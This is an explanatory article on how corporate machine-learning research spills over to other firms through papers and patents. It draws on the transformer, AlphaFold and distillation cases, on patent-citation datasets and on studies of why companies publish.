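# Does Corporate Machine-Learning Research Spill Over to Other Firms Through Publications and Patents?

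## What a research spillover is and how it is counted

A knowledge spillover is a gain that one firm gets from another firm's research without paying for it in full. One example comes from machine learning, the part of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. In 2017 a team at Google published the design of the transformer, a type of neural network, in a paper that other companies could read for free. OpenAI, Meta and many others then used the transformer to build their language models. Economists who study spillovers ask how much of a company's published research other firms use, who gains from it, and whether the company that paid for the work earns enough to keep publishing.

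The publishing firm (the firm whose researchers wrote the paper) usually runs a corporate machine-learning lab, a company research group whose members write scientific papers alongside, or instead of, working on products. An older data brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that nearly all the well-known corporate labs published far fewer machine-learning papers than universities did, although the corporate papers were cited more. The labs' most-cited work tended to have university co-authors, which makes it harder to say whose research it was.

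Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences and on arXiv because both are faster than journals. A conference such as NeurIPS reviews full papers by a fixed deadline and decides within a few months, while a journal can take a year or more. Many authors post their paper on arXiv, a free public server that does no peer review, before the conference decides. Anyone, including rivals, can then read it within days, before any referee has approved it.

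### Why knowledge is hard to sell and hard to keep

Many companies can use the same idea at once, whereas a computer chip can sit in only one company's data centre at a time. Economists call goods like ideas non-rival. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of public support for computing research, illustrates this with Thomas Jefferson's line, "he who lights his taper at mine receives light without darkening me." Discovering an idea is expensive, but each later use costs close to nothing. Using an idea doesn't wear it out, though people may need costly training before they can use it.

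Knowledge is also only partly excludable, meaning its owner can keep some people from using it, at some expense, but not everyone. Using an idea tends to expose it. Even a company that explains nothing reveals something when it shows a result nobody else can match, because the National Research Council points out that knowing something can be done is a step towards finding out how.

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a firm will have trouble making money by selling its discoveries. Any buyer can copy the information at little cost and resell it, which ends the seller's monopoly. Buyers also cannot judge what the information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free.

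Patents limit the spread of knowledge, but Arrow thought them "only a partial barrier". His example is a metal found, after long testing, to resist high heat. In principle, everyone who uses the metal for that property should pay the discoverer. So should a second inventor whom the discovery prompts to test chemically related metals, and anyone who profits from what the second inventor finds. No patent office could administer such a system. Employees who change jobs also carry knowledge to their new employers.

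Arrow concluded that a free-enterprise economy will spend too little on research, for three reasons. Research is risky, and nobody will insure a firm against failing at it. The firm captures only part of the value of its findings. And because a finding can serve more users at no extra cost, any price high enough to reward the firm will turn away users who could have benefited. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose only product is information used in other people's research.

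Once a finding exists, society benefits most if everyone can use it for free, but free access weakens the motive to look for the next one.

Richard Nelson made a related argument in a 1959 paper on the economics of basic science. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) recalled arguing that universities and public laboratories were generally better places for basic research, because they were much more inclined than business labs to make their findings fully public. He still held that patents on basic findings do harm, since progress needs many people trying competing ideas, but he admitted that he had been wrong to assume the law forbade such patents. He had also come to think that "market failure" alone was a weak explanation of why universities do science.

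The underinvestment claim, as the National Research Council stresses, is about how much basic research firms fund. Firms will pay for some, for reasons that include keeping up with the scientific frontier, but for less than they would if they could collect all the benefits. Companies that pay for basic machine-learning research and give it away are therefore not quite a counterexample.

### Private return, social return and business stealing

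The private return on research is what the firm that paid for it earns on it. The social return is society's total gain, net of losses, relative to the cost. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998), benefits that spill over to other firms raise the social return without changing the private return.

That description fits a spillover to a firm in an unrelated business, but it fits less well when the reader is a rival, a firm that sells in the same product markets as the publishing firm. A rival can use the finding to win the publisher's customers, which lowers the publisher's private return.

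Economists use the term "business stealing" for profit that a firm gains by taking customers from rivals. Suppose a company spends heavily to make its chatbot slightly better than a competitor's, and a million subscribers switch. Most of the company's gain comes at the competitor's expense. Society gains only the slight improvement, which may be worth less than the research cost. Business stealing can therefore push firms to do too much research of a certain kind. The National Research Council lists two other pressures toward too much research: firms crowd into fields with large prizes, and they pay extra to finish a few months before everyone else.

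The Council judged that underinvestment was still the more likely outcome overall, based partly on a 1996 analysis by Charles Jones and John Williams. That judgement concerns research in general and predates modern machine learning, and such judgements often rest on little quantitative evidence. Tassey (2005) complained in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* that economists define underinvestment poorly and seldom measure it.

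### Publish, patent, do both, or keep quiet

How much spills over depends in part on what the firm does with a finding.

If a firm publishes a finding without patenting it, anyone may read and use it, but the publication also makes it hard for anyone else to patent the same thing later.

A patent gives a firm the right, for a limited time, to exclude others from using its invention. In return, American rules require the firm to describe the invention fully enough that a skilled practitioner could make and use it "without undue experimentation" (Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond the front page*). Competitors can therefore study the patent and look for another way to achieve the same result. The National Research Council noted in 1999 that patents mattered a great deal in pharmaceuticals and less in computing.

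A firm can also publish and patent the same invention, but it may have to apply for the patent first, because an invention must be new to be patented and the inventor's own paper can mean it no longer counts as new. Some countries allow a grace period (one year in the United States) in which inventors can publish first and apply afterwards. Researchers call the resulting patent and paper a patent-paper pair. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (Rose, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses data in which a pair is a patent and a paper about the same invention, with at least one inventor among the paper's authors. Outsiders can learn from the paper freely but may need permission to sell what the patent covers.

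A firm can also keep the finding secret, but it then has little legal recourse if others work it out lawfully, for instance by taking the product apart. Secrecy also has a cost for society, because other firms spend money to rediscover what one firm already knows. Machine-learning labs often describe a project's method in a paper but keep the training data or the code secret.

### From a paper to a patent

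Economists cannot observe engineers reading papers, so they look for written evidence. The most important evidence here is the patent-to-paper citation, a reference in a patent to a scientific paper, which patent specialists also call a non-patent reference. Researchers dispute whether such a reference shows that the inventor learned anything from the paper. Even establishing that "firm B's patent cites firm A's research" takes four steps.

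The researcher first finds the reference. An American patent has an official list of earlier work on its front page, followed by a long specification that describes the invention and can also contain references. Applicants, their lawyers and the government's examiner all contribute to the front-page list, while references in the specification come more often from the inventors. Front-page references are easier to collect because each has its own line, whereas those in the specification appear mid-sentence.

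To find references to scientific articles, Marx and Fuegi (2020), in *Understanding the Scientific Heritage of Innovation*, used software to search the full text of US patents since 1836 for four-digit numbers that might be years. It found about 70 million. The software extracted the 500 characters around each number, discarded false matches such as "windows 2000" and "1900 angstroms", and separated references that ran together. A machine-learning program searched the same text. Together, the two methods found 13.1 million references to scientific articles, with nearly 25 percent more matches than machine learning alone.

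The software then matches each reference to a particular paper by comparing author names, title words, journal, volume and page numbers with a large catalogue of publications. It has to allow for errors in the references. For example, an 1878 patent credits the theory of the mechanical equivalent of heat to "Jule", but the software still found James Joule's article. It gives each match a confidence score. At one setting, 99.4 percent of the matches that Marx and Fuegi sampled were correct, and the software found 87.6 percent of the references in a test set that assistants had verified by hand.

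The choice of catalogue matters especially for machine learning. In an earlier project, Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat searched for articles from 248 leading journals, a method that misses anything published only at a conference. Papers that appear both on arXiv and in conference proceedings will also be counted twice unless duplicates are removed.

The third step assigns the paper to a firm, using the institutions that its authors list. This requires linking DeepMind to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and deciding whether a paper by two Google employees and three professors counts as Google's in full or only in part. The last step assigns the patent to a firm, using the owner listed in the record as the "assignee", often under the name of a subsidiary. The researcher can then check whether the two firms are the same and, if they aren't, whether they compete.

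Most researchers now start from an open dataset that Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi built, rather than doing the first two steps themselves. *Reliance on science* (Marx and Fuegi, 2020) introduced the front-page citations, which cover patents granted worldwide, and Marx and Fuegi later added the references in the text. The June 2024 version, *Reliance on Science* (2024), runs through 2023. It gives each citation a confidence score from 1 to 10 and records whether the applicant or the examiner supplied it and where in the patent it appears. Rose and colleagues put the dataset's size at around 47 million links from about 7 million patents, with some 34 million of the links from the US patent office. *Open science, open innovation?* (Maddi, Abdin and De Pretis, 2026) used it to study 3.2 million references that inventors had cited. Alternatives include a dataset of in-text references in American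 and European patents from *Tracing science-technology-linkages* (Abbasiantaeb, Verberne and Wang, 2025).

Many studies count only the scientific citations on a patent's front page, which leaves out many that appear in the text. Marx and Fuegi found that fewer than one in eight scientific citations appear in both places. In-text citations fell from 80 percent of the total in the late 1970s to barely 40 percent by 2019.

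### One paper, seven patents

Take an invented case. In 2016 firm A publishes a paper on image recognition, and seven patents later cite it.

| Owner of the citing patent | Patents | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 1 | Internal use |
| Rivals of A | 3 | Spillover to rivals |
| Firms in other industries | 2 | Other spillover |
| A university | 1 | Other spillover, but not to a firm |

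Of the seven citations, one is firm A's own and six come from outside the firm, including three from rivals. Measuring how much firms gain from one another means excluding the university's patent, which leaves five of the six outside citations. The patent does count when measuring the social return.

These labels are provisional. If one of the rivals pays A a licence fee that covers everything it gained, there is no spillover, but the citation would not show the payment. If A starts selling medical scanners and one of the two firms in other industries already makes them, that firm becomes a rival. The count also gives every patent equal weight, though one may protect a product with huge sales and another an invention that nobody ever builds.

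The method of counting can also change the result. Suppose two of the rivals' patents cite A's paper only in the body. A study that counts only front-page citations will find five patents instead of seven, and the rivals' share will drop from 43 percent to 20 percent, although nobody's use of the research has changed.

The count also depends on when the patent data end. In a sample of patents from the European Patent Office, Rose and colleagues found that the median cited paper was eight years old when the patent came out. The lag may well be shorter in machine learning. Even so, a study whose patent data end in 2019 gives firm A's paper only three years to collect citations, and some of the seven patents would probably not be in the data yet.

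## The view that published research mostly benefits other firms

A firm that reads a published finding pays roughly what it costs to understand the paper and apply the finding. The publisher pays for that too, as well as for the research itself and every project that failed. So unless the publisher can do far more with the finding than any other firm can, the other firms together will probably gain more than it does. People who hold this view usually cite the transformer, which rivals used to build products that compete with Google's.

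### What Google's paper disclosed

The best translation programs of the time were mostly recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word after another. Each step has to wait for the one before, so extra processors do little to speed up training. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues described a network that uses attention instead of recurrence. For each word it processes, an attention layer gives every word in the text a weight and draws most on the words with the largest weights. To work out what "it" refers to in a long sentence, for example, the network can draw on a noun twenty words back in a single step.

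The central calculation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network computes a query, a key and a value from each word, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares one word's query with the keys of all the words to give each of them a score, and divides the scores by the square root of d, the length of a key, to stop them from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output for the word is the weighted average of all the values. A computer can do this for every word at once.

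Readers faced few other obstacles to building a working copy. Vaswani and colleagues gave the layer sizes and training settings, tested the network on public translation data, and released their code. Training their largest model took three and a half days on eight graphics chips, which a start-up or a university group could afford.

OpenAI named its GPT models, short for "generative pre-trained transformer", after the design. Anthropic built Claude on it, and Meta built Llama on it. Aidan Gomez, one of the paper's eight authors, later co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, so part of what Cohere gained came through him rather than through the paper. Google also used the transformer in its search engine and later in its Gemini models. Everyone agrees that Google benefited, but they disagree about how its benefit compares with that of other firms and whether those firms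 paid anything for theirs.

### What Google patented

Google sought patent protection for the design. It filed its first application on 23 May 2017, twenty days before the paper appeared on arXiv, and so avoided the risk that its own publication would count against the patent. The resulting US patent, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), names the same eight people as the paper, which makes the two a patent-paper pair. The inventors explain that the number of operations needed to relate two positions grows with the distance between them in older designs but stays constant with attention. They include the sine and cosine formulas used to represent each word's position in the sentence. They list translation, speech recognition, summarization, question answering, image description and the prediction of medical treatments as possible uses.

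Google has kept adding to this family of patents. Canada issued one in October 2023 that lists Polosukhin and Vaswani (2023) among the inventors, and the United States granted another in February 2025, according to *Illia Polosukhin*, Patent Leaderboard's web page on his patents.

A common explanation for why these patents did not stop OpenAI is that GPT models differ from the design Google patented. The 2017 transformer has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. GPT models have only a decoder, which treats the user's text and its own answer as one running sequence. In *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly*, a contributor to an online forum understood Google's patent to cover only the two-part design and therefore not GPT-2. The contributor also thought OpenAI would have struggled to patent the decoder-only version itself, because Google's earlier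 work was already public.

That explanation leaves out a second set of patents. On 27 October 2017, months before OpenAI released the first GPT, Google filed an application for a transformer with no encoder. In the published version, Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks*, claim a method with these steps:

1. Join the input text to whatever output the system has produced so far.
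2. Run the combined sequence through a decoder whose attention layers are masked, so that no position can draw on later ones.
3. Produce a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).
4. Select a token, add it to the output and repeat.

This is close to a general description of how a chatbot writes. Patent Leaderboard's *Ryan Sepassi* lists six American patents with this title, granted between January 2023 and July 2025. The granted claims may be narrower than those in the application, since examiners often make applicants narrow them. A rival's product infringes only if it does everything in at least one granted claim. Still, it's too simple to say that Google patented the wrong half of the transformer.

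### Whether anyone has paid

许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), reports that Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, calls the 2017 paper a cautionary tale. Abdalla says Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody pays Google for it.

Google does not appear to have reported any licence income from the transformer, and the court record fits Abdalla's account. A litigation database, Stanford Law School's *Google LLC*, lists only one case in which Google asserts patents, which it brought in 2022 against the loudspeaker maker Sonos. The database lists 81 cases in which Google is the alleged infringer, including some that Google started, such as one against the firm EyesMatch.

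None of this rules out payment, because companies can agree a licence without going to court and keep the terms private. They can also compensate each other without money, for instance by each promising not to sue the other. If OpenAI or Meta had such an understanding with Google, Google would still be getting something for its patents. A company that is sued far more often than it sues can use its patents to threaten countersuits, and it has a reason not to encourage other firms to enforce theirs. Google has complained of a rush to patent AI, including model architectures, and has warned that some of the claims may be invalid.

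Some websites estimate what patents are worth, but these estimates are no substitute for licence income. Patent Leaderboard values the first decoder-only patent at approximately $46,717,000. It gives the same value to another Google patent from the same day, on moving data between processors, so the estimate can't depend much on what either invention does.

It may also be too early to tell, because patent lawsuits over new technology often lag behind the products, as the patent lawyer Alexis Cohen points out in Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026). Cohen gives the example of smartphones, where lawsuits rose sharply in the years after the phones went on sale. In 2025 the American patent office granted more than 32,000 patents in the class that includes neural networks, up from 426 in 2008, but owners asserted patents from that class in only 53 district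 court lawsuits filed in 2025. Google's main transformer patents should run until 2038 if Google keeps paying the fees.

Collecting might be hard even then. Cohen reports that nearly all the district court cases of this kind that have ended were settled, voluntarily dismissed or won by the accused firm on the ground that the patent was invalid. In 2025 an appeals court held that applying generic machine-learning techniques in a particular setting is not enough to qualify for a patent. Google's patent claims cover a new network design, so the ruling may not apply to them, but a rival facing a large bill would argue that it does.

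So the transformer very likely produced a large spillover, but how large is unclear. The obvious first step in measuring it would be to count the patents that cite the paper and sort them by owner, as in the invented case of firm A. No one seems to have published a dated count of this kind, so even the share of citing patents that belong to Google's rivals is unknown.

The exchange between AI companies does look lopsided by another measure. 许 describes a study in which John Ioannidis, who researches scientific practice at Stanford, and his team examined all 317 AI companies that had been private and worth over $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never published a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. OpenAI alone received almost 40 percent of the citations to such papers. Many of these companies presumably build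 on published designs such as the transformer while publishing few papers themselves. But the team did not check what the companies used, and it did not count the blog posts, technical reports, code or released models through which many of them share their work.

### AlphaFold and the drug companies

Transformer users had to build something before they benefited, whereas DeepMind, a Google-owned lab, gave outsiders a finished result with AlphaFold. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Drug researchers want these shapes because most drugs work by binding to a protein, and measuring one shape in the laboratory can take months or years.

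DeepMind published the method and code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021. It also opened a free database of predicted protein shapes with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research body. The database grew to more than 200 million shapes in 2022. Drug companies could use it on the same terms as universities, and their chemists did not need to know any machine learning.

Dubach (2026), in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, estimates that DeepMind's training run cost under $1 million, for 11 days on 128 of Google's own chips. This rough figure comes from a personal blog and excludes the years of salaries and failed attempts that came before. If it is even roughly right, DeepMind spent most of the money on finding the method, which it then gave away.

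When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it set tighter terms than for the previous version, offering only a website for non-commercial use. It released the code some months later, but gave the trained parameters only to academics who applied for them. By then its sister company Isomorphic Labs was designing drugs, so other drug companies were competitors.

Drug companies' gains so far are less clear than the number of downloadable shapes suggests. David Pearlman, a drug-discovery scientist, found in *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?* (2026) that regulators had not approved a single AI-designed drug as of September 2026. Supporters of AI drug discovery reply that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules pass Phase 1 trials, nearly double the historical rate. Pearlman answers that Phase 1 mostly tests whether low doses are safe in healthy volunteers. In Phase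 2, where researchers start to test whether a drug works, AI-discovered molecules succeed about as often as any others.

He says this is because scientists understand too little about how the body responds to a drug. He gives the example of torcetrapib, a Pfizer heart drug that raised "good" cholesterol by 72 percent, as its designers intended. Pfizer had to stop the trial early because patients taking it died at a 58 percent higher rate than those on a placebo. The drug also acted on an unrelated hormonal pathway. Nobody had foreseen this, and knowing the exact shape of the intended target would not have revealed it.

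This is weaker evidence against a spillover than it may seem. A conventional drug may have benefited a good deal from AlphaFold, while an AI-designed drug may not have used it at all. Drugs also tend to take more than a decade to get from the first laboratory work to approval, so few that began with a 2021 database could have reached the market by 2026. A company that avoids six months of laboratory work has gained something even if its drug later fails. Pearlman's evidence does count against using the size of the database to measure its value to industry.

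AlphaFold also shows how much a company can take from public research before it contributes anything in return. Pearlman notes that DeepMind could learn from half a century of curated protein structures and large collections of sequence data. Scientists, many of them publicly funded, had measured those structures and deposited them in an open archive. According to Pearlman, Google now plans to move much of the AlphaFold team to Gemini or Isomorphic, which will leave fewer people working on the part of AlphaFold that outsiders can use.

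### An idea that passed through Google

Researchers at Cornell University developed distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one, in 2006. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google extended it to neural networks in a 2015 paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) gives this as an example of what a company can add to an academic idea.

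Suppose a large model classifies a photograph of a husky and assigns a 90 percent chance to husky, 9 percent to wolf and almost none to truck. An ordinary label would contain only "husky". A small model trained on the full set of percentages also learns that huskies resemble wolves, and it can come close to the large model's accuracy using much less memory and computing power. Google wanted such a model because it could run on a phone. Google also had the speech and image data and the computers to show that the method worked at scale, which the Cornell group had not done for neural networks.

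Hinton's team submitted the paper to a conference, which rejected it, and it has remained an arXiv preprint. By May 2023 it had more than 14,000 citations on Google Scholar. Distillation has since become a standard way to make a large model cheaper to run, and some companies now apply it to the outputs of their rivals' models.

Google deserves credit for only part of what other firms have gained from distillation. It took a method developed at Cornell and made it work on large neural networks. A measure that assigns the whole benefit to Google's 2015 paper, because that is the paper people cite, will count spillovers from Cornell as spillovers from Google.

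### Citations to company papers in general

To find out whether the distillation paper was a fluke, Yue first compared papers at the top AI conferences. Those with at least some corporate involvement received an average of 115 citations, and those without received 38. At first sight, a company's participation seems to triple how much others use a paper.

Most of that gap exists because companies such as Google and Meta hire researchers who already write highly cited papers. Those researchers would have kept writing them at a university.

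To separate the two explanations, Yue looked at 3,965 AI researchers who held university and company posts at the same time and had together written 77,847 papers. He compared the papers each researcher wrote with a university team to those the same researcher wrote with a company team, which kept talent roughly constant. The advantage of the company papers fell from 202 percent to between 12 and 44 percent, depending on how he set up the analysis.

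A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Twelve percent of 38 citations is about 5, and 44 percent is about 17. The raw gap is 77. On those figures the company's involvement accounts for somewhere between a sixteenth and a little over a fifth of it. (The calculation is only rough because the smaller percentages refer to citations that Yue had adjusted for differences between fields.)

Yue explains the remaining effect with a simple model. A researcher has several ideas, each with some value to science and some value to the company. At a university, she picks the idea with the most scientific value. A company pushes her towards ideas that are worth more to the company, which tends to lower the scientific value of what she picks. But the company also gives her more data, computing power and engineering help. When the same idea is best for both science and the company, the push doesn't lower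 the scientific value of her choice, and she still gets the extra resources.

If the model is right, corporate involvement should make the largest difference among the most-cited papers, where the two interests coincide. Yue found that it did, raising citations by 7 percent at the tenth percentile, 10 percent at the median and 16 percent at the ninetieth. It also raised a paper's chance of reaching the top 5 percent by 54 percent. The effect was larger at companies with more resources, which Yue measured by how many other papers the company published that year.

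With their company teams, the same researchers wrote more on engineering and language processing, which were closer to the firm's interests, and less on problems from medicine, biochemistry and physics. Outsiders therefore get better-cited research on the questions that interest Google or Meta, and may get less on other questions. Other researchers may then take up the same topics, since a paper from a company with unmatched data and computers is a good guide to what will work in practice. If enough of them do, the field's later papers will cluster around the interests of a few firms. That still benefits outsiders in the same line of business, but it's of little use to a firm whose problem the field has stopped working on.

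Comparing each researcher with herself does not remove every difference between the papers. Someone with two jobs may take her most promising idea to the company because it has the computers, and the company will then get credit for the idea. Researchers with two jobs are also unusual. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, found that papers with a company author attract considerably more online attention in news stories, blogs and social media. Some of the extra citations may come from people who heard of the paper that way.

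A more basic limitation is that Yue counted citations by papers, and such citations don't measure products, sales or cost savings at other firms. A paper with 115 citations has influenced other researchers, or at least they have acknowledged it, but many of them work at universities and some work for the company that published it. An engineer at a bank who reads the paper and builds a better fraud detector will probably never write a paper that cites it. Yue's results support the claim that companies publish research that others find worth citing, but showing that other firms profit from it would require different evidence.

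### Are the famous cases typical?

The transformer, AlphaFold and distillation are famous because they succeeded. Google has published thousands of other papers, most of them far less influential. Three examples chosen for their success are therefore weak evidence that corporate research in general greatly benefits rivals.

Meeting this objection requires looking at all the papers, not only the ones people remember. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did this in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, which covers hundreds of thousands of papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. Among papers from 2015, those by all-company teams were 74 percent more likely than those by all-academic teams to reach the top tenth for citations within five years. The companies' advantage remained after adjusting for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige.

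They also compared well-known models. In 2022, company teams produced 25 state-of-the-art models and academic teams produced 2. This comparison can't resolve the objection because the list included only models with at least 1,000 citations, which left out failures from both groups.

Typical company papers are also well cited, not only the best ones. Färber and Tampakis describe a study by Hagendorff and Meding of 10,000 machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2019, in which company papers had the higher median citation count at every conference and in every year. A few papers as heavily cited as the transformer paper could not produce that result, because they would hardly move a median. Hagendorff and Meding also found that academic papers mentioned fashionable topics about two years later than company papers did. Academics may have been following the companies, or companies may have hired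 people who were already working on those topics.

The evidence is mixed. Hartmann and Henkel found no significant difference in quality between company and academic papers among 15,000 articles from five AI conferences between 2004 and 2016. Färber and Tampakis suggest that citation patterns may have changed in more recent years. Their own sample, which is much broader and covers roughly the decade up to 2021, does show an advantage for company papers. Liang and colleagues found that academic teams wrote more novel papers, meaning papers that combined earlier work in less usual ways. In 2020, the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high on that measure as the median company paper.

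So company papers are cited more than academic ones even when the papers aren't selected for their success. The famous cases are a poor guide to what happens to an ordinary company paper, but they matter a great deal to the total gain for other firms, because a few papers probably account for most of it. An average that excluded them would be as misleading as one that included only them. The fair comparison weighs the gains from the rare successes against the cost of the whole lab, including the papers that nobody used.

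Other firms' gain from Google's transformer paper is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Other groups were working on related ideas. The references in Google's transformer patent include a March 2017 paper by Lin and colleagues that used self-attention to represent sentences, and a paper by Gehring and colleagues at Facebook, dated eleven days before Google's first application, that used another method to translate without recurrence. If one of these groups, or someone else, would have published the transformer a year later, then Google's paper gave OpenAI and the others a one-year head start. That could still be worth billions of dollars to companies in a race, but it is much less than the value of everything they have since built on the design.

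## The view that the publishing firm gets much of the benefit back

Google's managers could have kept the transformer secret for a year or two. They let the team publish it, as they had with many earlier results, knowing that competitors would read the paper. One explanation is that a firm can get back much of the value of the research it gives away. Publishing helps it attract better researchers, outsiders improve its methods at their own expense, and it may own the data or products that make those methods profitable.

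If this is right, one paper can produce both a large spillover and a good private return, because the firm's return can come from someone other than the rivals that benefit. Suppose a researcher accepts a lower salary at Google in exchange for permission to publish. The researcher has in effect paid for part of the work, while a rival can use the paper without paying anything. Evidence that publishing is profitable therefore helps explain why a firm would keep producing spillovers without a subsidy, but it doesn't mean the spillovers are smaller.

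### Choosing what to reveal

Selective revealing means publishing some knowledge so that outsiders improve it or build things that help the publisher. The term comes from *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (Henkel, 2006), a study of embedded Linux, the version of a free operating system that runs inside devices such as routers. From 268 responses, Henkel found that firms voluntarily gave many of their improvements back to the public code, and that other firms helped develop them further. He concluded that the benefits of openness seem to outweigh the drawbacks if firms deliberately choose what to reveal.

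Firms did not necessarily start with such a plan. Henkel, Schöberl and Alexy (2014), in *The emergence of openness*, traced how makers of components for these devices became more open, at first because their customers asked for it. Some makers then noticed that giving up legal rights over part of their work could be good for business, which encouraged them to give up more. Eventually the firms competed on how open they were.

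With research papers, the benefit takes longer to come back. After a firm publishes a method, university researchers and other companies test it, fix its weaknesses and extend it in follow-on papers (later papers that cite the original). Because the firm knows the original method well, it can read these papers and tell fairly quickly which improvements suit its products. It then builds those improvements into its products or patents something based on them. It doesn't have to find a partner, negotiate a contract or pay for the outsiders' failed attempts.

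Jee and Sohn (2023), in *A firm's creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over*, mention a much older case, the ironmakers of nineteenth-century England, who shared their production designs instead of patenting them. They also give IBM as a modern example of a firm that shares selectively. It publishes a great deal of AI research, but it holds a large portfolio of AI patents and keeps the key knowledge behind its Watson platform to itself. Google and Meta have similarly given away software for building models while keeping the data they collect from their users.

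### Hiring, access, patents and investors

A firm may have good reasons to publish even if nobody improves its method. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 studies of company publishing and sorted the reasons into five groups. Access to outside knowledge came up in 35 percent of the studies and hiring in 34 percent, followed by reputation, patent strategy and help with selling products. Most of the studies of individual firms covered a single industry, often pharmaceuticals or biotechnology, so they apply to machine-learning labs only by analogy.

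Hiring is probably the reason that applies best to machine learning. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reports that in the mid-2010s American technology companies hired many of the academics who had made the field's early breakthroughs and let them keep publishing. Researchers value publishing because papers build a reputation that they can take to their next job. A lab that permits publication can therefore recruit people who would otherwise stay at a university, and it may be able to pay them less.

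Rotolo and colleagues describe two attempts to measure the difference in pay. In 2004, Scott Stern studied postdoctoral biologists who were looking for jobs and found that the more science-oriented employers offered lower wages. Ten years later, Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach estimated how much extra a firm would have to pay researchers whom it forbids to publish. The amount was higher for researchers who had trained at top institutions or who thought themselves especially gifted. A lab that forbids publishing therefore probably has to pay the most extra to the researchers it most wants to hire.

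Biologists' wages are only a rough guide to wages at AI labs, where employers compete much harder for staff, but the same reasoning applies. If four labs bid for the same researcher and one of them forbids publication, that lab has to offer something else. The main drawback of letting researchers publish is that a paper also advertises them to other employers. Having his name on the transformer paper probably helped Aidan Gomez raise money for Cohere.

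Links with academia matter because much of what scientists know never appears in print. Rotolo and colleagues cite the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who thought of basic research as an "admission ticket" to academic networks. Scientists share data, laboratory details and early findings more readily with people they expect to share in return, and they may shut out company researchers who share nothing themselves. Doing research and talking to other researchers also build absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to understand and use research done elsewhere. A firm that stopped publishing could still read everyone else's papers, but might understand them later and less well.

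Publishing can also draw university researchers towards the firm's own problems. Jee and Sohn (2022), in *Firms’ influence on the evolution of published knowledge*, looked for this in papers from major AI conferences and journals by tracing the chains of citations along which the field developed. Papers with a company author had more influence on that path than other papers, and papers written only by company researchers had especially strong influence. Jee and Sohn accounted for the earlier records of authors and their institutions, so reputation alone doesn't explain the result. It agrees with Yue's finding that corporate involvement shifts researchers towards the company's interests, but here the shift is among later researchers outside the company, whom it doesn't pay.

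A third motive is defensive publishing, or putting an idea in print so that other firms can't easily patent it. In 1994 the drug company Merck gave up the chance to own human gene sequences and put data on them in the public domain, so that nobody could patent the genes and block its work on heart drugs. A company that worries about a rush to patent AI, as Google does, could publish a network design for the same reason.

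Economists have worked out more elaborate versions in which two firms race to patent the same invention. The firm that is behind can publish what it knows, which raises the standard for novelty and forces the leader to make further progress before filing, giving the firm that is behind time to catch up. The leader can also publish, hoping to make the other firm give up by showing how far behind it is or by reducing the value of the patent. Either strategy can backfire if the publication contains what the other firm was missing. It's hard to say how often firms do any of this. Rotolo and colleagues found that much of the work on the subject is theory, and that researchers have tested this motive for publishing less than any other.

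Publications may also impress investors. A shareholder or venture capitalist usually can't judge a lab's unpublished work, but can see that a selective conference accepted its papers. Several studies in the review found that firms that publish more have higher market values. Investors may be rewarding the papers, or these firms may have good researchers who would have raised the firms' value anyway.

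Most of these returns don't require anyone else to use the research. A paper builds the researcher's reputation and protects the firm against other people's patents even if it helps no one make anything. But the firm benefits from follow-on work only if outsiders take up the idea, and they may include rivals.

### Data that make a public idea profitable

Companies also differ in what they can do with an idea once everyone has it. Economists use the term complementary assets for the data, computing power, products and staff a firm needs to profit from an idea. Hartmann and Henkel (2020), in *The rise of corporate science in AI*, argue that data explain why companies do and publish AI research while corporate science in general has declined. The firms that publish are the ones with the data, so they benefit most when the field advances.

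In a hypothetical example, Company A earns $20 billion a year from online advertising and publishes a method for predicting which advertisements people will click on. A university group improves the method, and the better version raises advertising revenue by half a percent for any company with enough data to use it.

- Company A gains $100 million a year.
- A smaller competitor with $1 billion in advertising revenue gains $5 million.
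- The university group gets a well-cited paper.

Company A can get much of the benefit back if it is much larger than the other firms that can use the improved method, even if it neither owns the method nor invented the improvement. It would gladly publish again next year, although the competitor paid nothing and is better off.

If the competitor instead earns $15 billion and has data of the same quality, it gains $75 million. The two companies will then probably compete for the same advertisers with the same improved tool, so some of the gain goes to the advertisers. A data advantage explains openness best when the publisher has far more data than its rivals, but Google and Meta both have a lot.

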